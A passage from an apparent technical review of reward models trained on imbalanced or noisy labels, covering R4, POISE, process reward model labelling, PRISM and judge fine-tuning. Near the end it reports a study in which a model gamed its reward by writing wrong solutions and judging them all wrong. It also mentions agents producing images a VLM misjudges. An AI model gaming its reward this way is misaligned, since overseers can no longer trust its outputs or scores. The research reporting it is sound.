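| Hopper | Six people, imbalanced | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

In the simulated tests, agents trained with R4 also learned significantly faster on Inverted Double Pendulum and Half Cheetah. Kharyal and colleagues report p-values below 0.03 for all three tasks, but the lowest p-value in their table for Reacher is 0.040. Because these datasets had equal numbers of each rating, R4's advantage there can't come from handling imbalance.

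The human ratings are a better test of that. Eight people took part, some in both tasks, and each reward model learned from 100 ratings by one person. Participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 grades, and some used a grade only once. R4 clearly beat RbRL on both tasks, so it can work with strongly skewed ratings. However, RbRL also gets worse when the number of grades is unsuitable, and people gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns. The study doesn't separate the effects of skew, the number of grades and inconsistent ratings, and it compared R4 with plain RbRL, without the corrections in ERL-VLM.

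In six more tasks, the agents received simulated ratings during training. R4's final return was significantly higher than RbRL's on four of them (for example, 737 against 77 on the walking task) and not significantly different on the two tasks with a four-legged robot. These tests compare complete methods, because R4 also used its changing classes, its own way of choosing segments and more frequent ratings early on.

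Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with wrong ratings on Inverted Double Pendulum, moving a chosen share of the ratings up or down by one class at random. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed performed about as well as RbRL with 10% changed. But this noise suits squared error unusually well, because for the middle classes, equal chances of moving up and down leave the average rating unchanged. A VLM that rates a closed drawer as fully open makes a much more harmful mistake. None of the R4 experiments used an AI model as the rater, so R4's performance on VLM ratings is untested.

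### Repairing scores with preference labels

R4 changes the loss but not the ratings. Wang, Zhan and colleagues instead correct GPT-5 mini's scores before training, using the conflicts described earlier, in which the winner of a comparison had the lower score.

Their method, POISE, trusts the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible. It lines up the items in a group from worst to best according to the preference labels, then finds new scores s′ that minimise

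$$\sum_i (s'_i - s_i)^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad s'_1 \leq s'_2 \leq \dots \leq s'_m$$

In the paper's example, four videos have the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5 when lined up this way. The 3 and the 2 are in the wrong order, so POISE replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which makes the final scores 1, 3, 3 and 5. This removes the reversal, but also any difference between the two middle videos. POISE removes every conflict from the training data partly because ties don't count as conflicts.

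Wang, Zhan and colleagues prove that if the preference order is correct, the new scores, before rounding, are at least as close to the true scores as the old ones were. Rounding can add error. If the two middle videos both deserve a 2, although one is slightly better, the original scores contained one error of one grade and the rounded scores contain two such errors. The researchers acknowledge this but found the effect small in their data.

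POISE changed 5,945 of 90,144 scores. GPT-5 mini's written explanations might no longer match those scores, so Wang, Zhan and colleagues left the explanations out of the first, supervised stage of training and used them in a later reinforcement learning stage. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL 4B on human-labelled test data. Error is measured on robot progress scores, and consistency is how often the model's scores and comparisons agree.

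| Training | Average error in grades | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All original scores, supervised stage only | 1.07 | 64.8% |
| Conflicting scores left out, supervised stage only | 1.08 | 67.1% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on the edited scores | 0.96 | 71.9% |

Leaving out the conflicting scores made the model more consistent but no more accurate. Accuracy improved only with the second stage, which trained the model on corrected scores. No comparison ran that stage on the same scores before correction, so the gain could come from the corrections, the extra training or both.

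POISE also depends on the rater's comparisons being better than its scores. Wang, Zhan and colleagues warn that it passes bias in the preference labels on to the scores. Müller and Kudenko tested an Ovis2 model that usually preferred whichever image came second. With a rater like that, POISE could replace good scores with worse ones. It also does not correct imbalance. If every video in a group has a score of 5, no preference label contradicts the scores, so POISE leaves them all at 5.

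## The same faults in reward models for language models

Developers of language models also train reward models on labels from a judge model (a rater model that reads text) or an automatic procedure. These labels are both imbalanced and noisy. A process reward model grades each step of a worked solution, usually in mathematics, as correct or incorrect, while other reward models give the whole answer one score.

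### Two ways to label a reasoning step

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge model to check each step of a solution in turn. They told it to stop at the first error, because later steps may depend on that error.

The alternative is sampling, in which nothing examines the step itself. A language model continues the solution k times from that step, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. The share of correct answers is

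$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{number of continuations with the correct answer}}{k}$$

Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one of the eight reaches the right answer. A soft label is the fraction of the eight that reach it, from 0 to 1.

### How sampling mislabels steps

Sampling measures whether a particular model can still solve the problem, not whether the step is correct. The model may fail after a correct step because the rest is too hard, or it may notice and correct an earlier mistake.

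Suppose each continuation has a probability s of reaching the right answer. The probability that the step gets the hard label "correct" is

$$1 - (1 - s)^8$$

With s = 10%, a step has a 57% chance of being labeled "correct". A correct step in a hard problem and a wrong step in an easy one could both have s = 10%, so sampling could not distinguish them. More continuations wouldn't help, because with 64 of them both steps would be labeled "correct" 99.9% of the time, and the wrong step would almost always be mislabeled.

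In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured these errors with four language models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. They also measured how often each model solved each problem from the beginning. When a model rarely solved a problem, sampling tended to place the first error too early. On problems the stronger Qwen model usually solved, it often placed the error too late because it could repair mistakes. The noise therefore depends on both the problem and the labelling model.

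### Sampling, a judge and people compared

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each method. The sampling and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels came from PRM800K, an older public dataset.

They used two tests. In best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight answers to each problem, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer. On ProcessBench, it must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on faulty and correct solutions. The last two columns give those accuracies for OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts of ProcessBench.

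| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | First error found | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. Best-of-8 favours sampling because both depend only on final answers, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. The best-of-8 differences are also small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three reward models.

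On OlympiadBench, the model trained on sampling labels rejected more than half of the correct solutions. One would expect this if the labelling model often failed to finish hard problems and so marked correct steps as wrong. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, sampling did better than the judge, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9.

The human labels gave the best F1 with less than a third as much data, but they covered different solutions, so the result can't be attributed to label quality alone. Comparing the sampling labels with the judge's labels isolates label quality, because only the labels changed.

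### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then kept a solution only if the sampling and judge labels marked the same step as the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. On ProcessBench, training on this subset gave much better results than training on the full set with sampling labels, and about the same results as training on the full set with judge labels.

The two methods make different kinds of mistakes, so their agreement is more informative than repeated answers from one rater. But Ding and colleagues found that sampling was most accurate on problems the labelling model usually solved, so a filter based on agreement is likely to discard many hard problems. Noise filters in image classification cause a similar problem when they remove rare examples.

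Filtering also affected how classification compared with regression. Zhang and colleagues trained on hard labels with cross-entropy and on soft labels with squared error. With 3 million unfiltered solutions, the two performed about equally well. After filtering reduced the data to 1.5 million, hard labels did much better on both tests.

They offer two explanations. A correct step should count as fully correct, but a soft label gives it a low score whenever the rest of the problem is hard. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 18 percentage points if the true share is 50%. However, the experiment changed both the labels and the loss, so it doesn't show that regression itself was at fault.

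### Correcting sampling labels without a judge

Ding and colleagues tried to reduce the noise without a second model. They divide the share of successful continuations by the share of attempts in which the same model solves the problem from the beginning, and cap the result at 1:

$$\hat{y} = \min\left(\frac{\hat{c}}{\text{success rate from the beginning}},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a weak model solves a problem 40% of the time from the beginning and 30% of the time after a certain step. A stronger model's rates are 80% and 60%. The soft labels are 0.3 and 0.6, but the corrected label is 0.75 for both.

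Because sampling often places the error slightly too late, they use these corrected labels only for the steps just before the apparent first error and hard labels for earlier steps. A cutoff of two steps before that error worked best. They run step-by-step sampling only on wrong solutions to problems that the model solves often enough.

Without these corrections, the reward model quickly overfitted the noisy labels. With them, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 101,000 solutions reached an F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, almost the same as with human labels. The labels came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. With 197,000 solutions and two more labelling models, the F1 rose to 59.1.

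Ding and colleagues highlight an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but the lower figure is the original language model's score when prompted to find errors, so the difference includes the whole effect of training. Although the averages were similar, the model trained on 101,000 solutions accepted only 45% of correct solutions on OlympiadBench, compared with 87% for the one trained on human labels. Some of the strictness caused by sampling therefore remained.

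### When most steps are correct

Step labels are usually imbalanced in the opposite direction from early robot ratings. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. One wrong step makes a solution wrong, even if all the steps before it are correct. They argue that this skew makes reward models score plausible mistakes too highly.

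On PRMBench, a test of step grading, the 7-billion-parameter reward model released by Zhang and colleagues accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of incorrect ones (the false-positive rate).

The skew in PRM800K can't directly explain this result, because Zhang and colleagues trained that model on their own filtered labels. Their data probably had a similar skew, since they removed every step after the first error, leaving at most one incorrect step per solution. But not every reward model accepts too many steps. In the same comparison, GenPRM-7B accepted only 26% of incorrect steps and rejected almost half of the correct ones.

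### Single labels and pairs

PRISM, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, trains on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the preference formula from the first section gives to the correct step.

To test the loss separately, they trained the released model further on the same correct and incorrect steps, once as single labels with cross-entropy and once as pairs. Single labels lowered the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 67.3%, and pairs lowered it to 61.8%.

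They acknowledge that developers can rebalance single labels, but consider this insufficient because cross-entropy is still computed on each step separately. Suppose a correct step has a score of 0.85 and a plausible but incorrect alternative has 0.80. The correct step already ranks higher, but cross-entropy still pushes the 0.80 strongly towards 0. The two steps may share most of their reasoning, so this can also lower the scores of correct steps. The pairwise loss acts only on the gap between the two scores.

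The experiment gives this argument some support. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect step, so the single-label run presumably had balanced data too, and it still improved less. Training on pairs therefore worked better than training on single labels for one small balanced dataset. But the researchers report no run with class weights or balanced sampling on the full dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how much rebalancing could help.

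A lower false-positive rate can also come from a model that has simply become stricter. Like other preference labels, the pairs don't fix where "correct" begins, and the false-positive rate depends on that cut-off. The full results therefore need to include correct steps that the model rejects:

| Training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
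| Pairs, 12,000 | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Single labels with added hard examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM (pairs, added hard examples and curriculum) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM accepts far fewer incorrect steps than the released model but rejects about three times as many correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues also varied the cut-off and found that PRISM had a better trade-off between these two errors, so greater strictness can't explain the whole gain.

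Most of PRISM's improvement came after hard examples and a curriculum were added. Each hard example is a step moved to an earlier point in the same solution, where it would skip the reasoning in between, and labeled incorrect. This raised the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels. Some of these steps could be valid shortcuts, which may partly explain why PRISM rejects more correct steps.

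The curriculum starts with pairs that the model already separates clearly and moves on to closer ones. It discards pairs in which the model scores the step labeled incorrect higher. Some of these may have wrong labels, but others show the model making the mistakes that the method is supposed to correct. Like the small-loss trick described earlier, the curriculum has no way to separate the two.

### Why false positives can matter more

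Agrawal and colleagues also explain why accepting a wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting a right one. Suppose a reward model marks each of many answers as acceptable or not, and a program picks one of the acceptable answers. If p is the share of answers that are right, α the false-positive rate and β the share of right answers rejected, the chance of picking a right answer approaches

$$\frac{p(1 - \beta)}{p(1 - \beta) + (1 - p)\alpha}$$

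as the number of answers grows. If α is zero, the limit is 100%, and rejecting some right answers only means that the program needs more attempts. If α is above zero, more attempts can't remove the ceiling.

However, Agrawal and colleagues consider the two kinds of error separately. When both occur, rejecting right answers lowers the ceiling too. If half the answers were right, the released model's error rates would give a ceiling of 58%. PRISM's rates would raise it to 65%, and its lower false-positive rate would raise it to 68% if no right answers were rejected. These figures are illustrative, because the error rates were measured on steps and the formula applies to whole answers.

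The effect on a trained policy was mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM as the reward and 31.2% with the released reward model. With PRISM, it also did better on two other tests, scored zero either way on one, and did slightly worse on two. On ProcessBench, PRISM's F1 was about the same as before for the GSM8K subset and slightly lower for the OlympiadBench subset.

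### From whole-answer scores to pairs

A judge model can also score whole answers, as a VLM rates whole episodes of robot behaviour. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, was an influential early dataset of this kind. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and many developers used the scores to form preference pairs for training.

In an early release, Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, found hundreds of answers that had the top score of 10 but highly negative written critiques. These labelling errors were easy to find by sorting the answers by score and reading the critiques of the top-scoring ones.

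Such a mistake affects regression and pairwise training differently. If a reward model correctly predicts 2 for a poor answer, a recorded 10 produces a gradient of magnitude 16 under squared error, compared with 2 for a recorded 3. Under the pairwise loss, the gradient from a single pair never exceeds 1, but the wrong score can affect several pairs because the poor answer now ranks above all three alternatives. A common recipe makes only one pair per prompt, matching the highest-scoring answer with one of the others at random. If the poor answer was really the worst of the four, that pair would be wrong.

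Pairs have another advantage when a judge is more lenient on some prompts. Suppose it gives two answers 8 and 9 on an easy prompt, and two equally good answers 4 and 5 on a hard one. Regression trains the reward model to reproduce the four-point difference between the prompts, although this difference can't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Pairs remove the difference by keeping only the order of answers within each prompt, but this also discards how far apart those answers were rated.

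The step-label experiments give only indirect evidence about which approach works better with judge scores. PRISM's comparison favours pairs over single labels, but it used human labels with just two classes. Zhang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels using regression on sampling results, without any pairs.

### Imbalance in training the judge

Developers can also fine-tune the judge itself, and skewed labels then affect every score it produces. *RecGPT Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2025) describes judges for a recommendation system on the shopping app Taobao. People grade the system's outputs (on some criteria as "excellent", "good" or "bad"), and the judges learn from these grades. The team found that the grades were severely imbalanced and that the judges favoured the most common one.

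Their correction adds examples of rare grades from earlier rounds of annotation and removes some examples of common grades, keeping mostly recent ones. This gives the judge new examples of the rare grades, whereas stratified sampling from a small dataset repeats the same ones. But the standards for a good recommendation change over time, so the older grades may be out of date. Any resulting label noise would be concentrated in the rare grades.

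The team says the correction improved accuracy, especially on rare grades, but gives no figures for this improvement. Their published figures compare judges before and after fine-tuning. On descriptions of users' interests, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 76.9%. The precision and recall figures imply that about 65% of these descriptions deserved to pass, so a judge that passed everything would have been nearly as accurate as the original one. They also imply that the original judge passed about 88% of the bad descriptions and the fine-tuned one about 39%. This is a large improvement, but fine-tuning on any human grades might have produced much of it.

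### Larger rewards for rare verdicts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*. They train one language model both to solve mathematics problems and to judge its own solutions. A program compares each final answer with the known one to determine whether the model's verdict of "correct" or "wrong" is accurate. The model receives a reward of 0.7 for an accurate verdict and nothing for an inaccurate one.

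Early in training, only about 10% of the solutions were correct. A model that always answered "wrong" would then earn 0.63 on average, more than the 0.56 earned by one that judged both kinds of solution with 80% accuracy. To remove this incentive, Yang and colleagues divided the reward by how common each kind of solution was. If E is the share of correct solutions, the rewards for right verdicts become

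$$\frac{0.35}{E} \text{ for a correct solution}, \qquad \frac{0.35}{1 - E} \text{ for a wrong one}$$

When the rarer verdict makes up 10% of the examples, a correct answer earns a reward of 3.5 on those examples and 0.39 on the rest. Always giving the same verdict now earns an average of 0.35, while the 80% accurate model still earns 0.56. This is inverse-frequency class weighting applied to a reward instead of a loss.

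They also tried a filter that keeps one correct and one wrong solution to each problem and drops problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong. The table gives average results over five mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Solutions to judge | Accuracy of verdicts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random sample, weighted rewards | 77.4% | 58.0% |
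| Balanced filter | 78.6% | 59.3% |

The verdict test had equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so a constant verdict would have scored 50%. Weighting gave about two thirds of the filter's gain in verdict accuracy. The rest of the gain may not come from balance alone, because the filter also removes the easiest and hardest problems.

The labels in this experiment come from checking answers, so they contain almost none of the errors a judge would make. The rewards are still noisy, because a model can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. To reduce this noise, Yang and colleagues had the model revise its solution using the critique and gave an extra reward if the revision was correct. This improved both judging and problem solving.

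They found a more extreme failure when they rewarded the model only for its verdicts while it kept writing the solutions it judged. The model learned to write wrong solutions and judge them all wrong, which earned the full reward. Adding a reward for solving the problems, or fixing the set of solutions in advance, prevented this.

### What applies to robot ratings

Most of these text reward models learn from a fixed dataset, so their errors don't change which examples they are trained on next, as they do in ERL-VLM. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is closer to ERL-VLM, but their model controlled both the behaviour and the verdicts. A robot agent can't change the VLM's ratings in the same way, although it can learn to produce images that the VLM misjudges.

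Unlike RbRL, these text models don't use class boundaries that depend on the batch. Yang and colleagues found that weighted rewards helped, but class weights may not help RbRL because they leave its boundaries unchanged. Balanced data is more likely to help in both settings.

The effect of balancing also depends on which ratings are rare. Balancing should make a reward model give lower scores when most reasoning steps are correct, because it gives more weight to examples of mistakes, but it can make the model give higher scores when most robot images show failure. The risk of inflated scores is another reason to check the rare ratings before repeating them.

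An agreement filter could do this checking, but sampling continuations is rarely practical with robots, because a real robot would have to return to the same half-finished state many times. A simulator can return to a state easily, but it would need a program that recognises success, and such a program can already supply a reward. It would be easier to check whether VLMs from different developers agree, or whether ratings agree with preference labels.

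The pairwise loss could work with images from the same task, but PRISM's method of creating hard examples would not work on them. A reasoning step is wrong if it comes too early, whereas a later image of a drawer being opened usually shows progress. Labelling the later image as the worse of two would teach the reward model to prefer images that show less progress.
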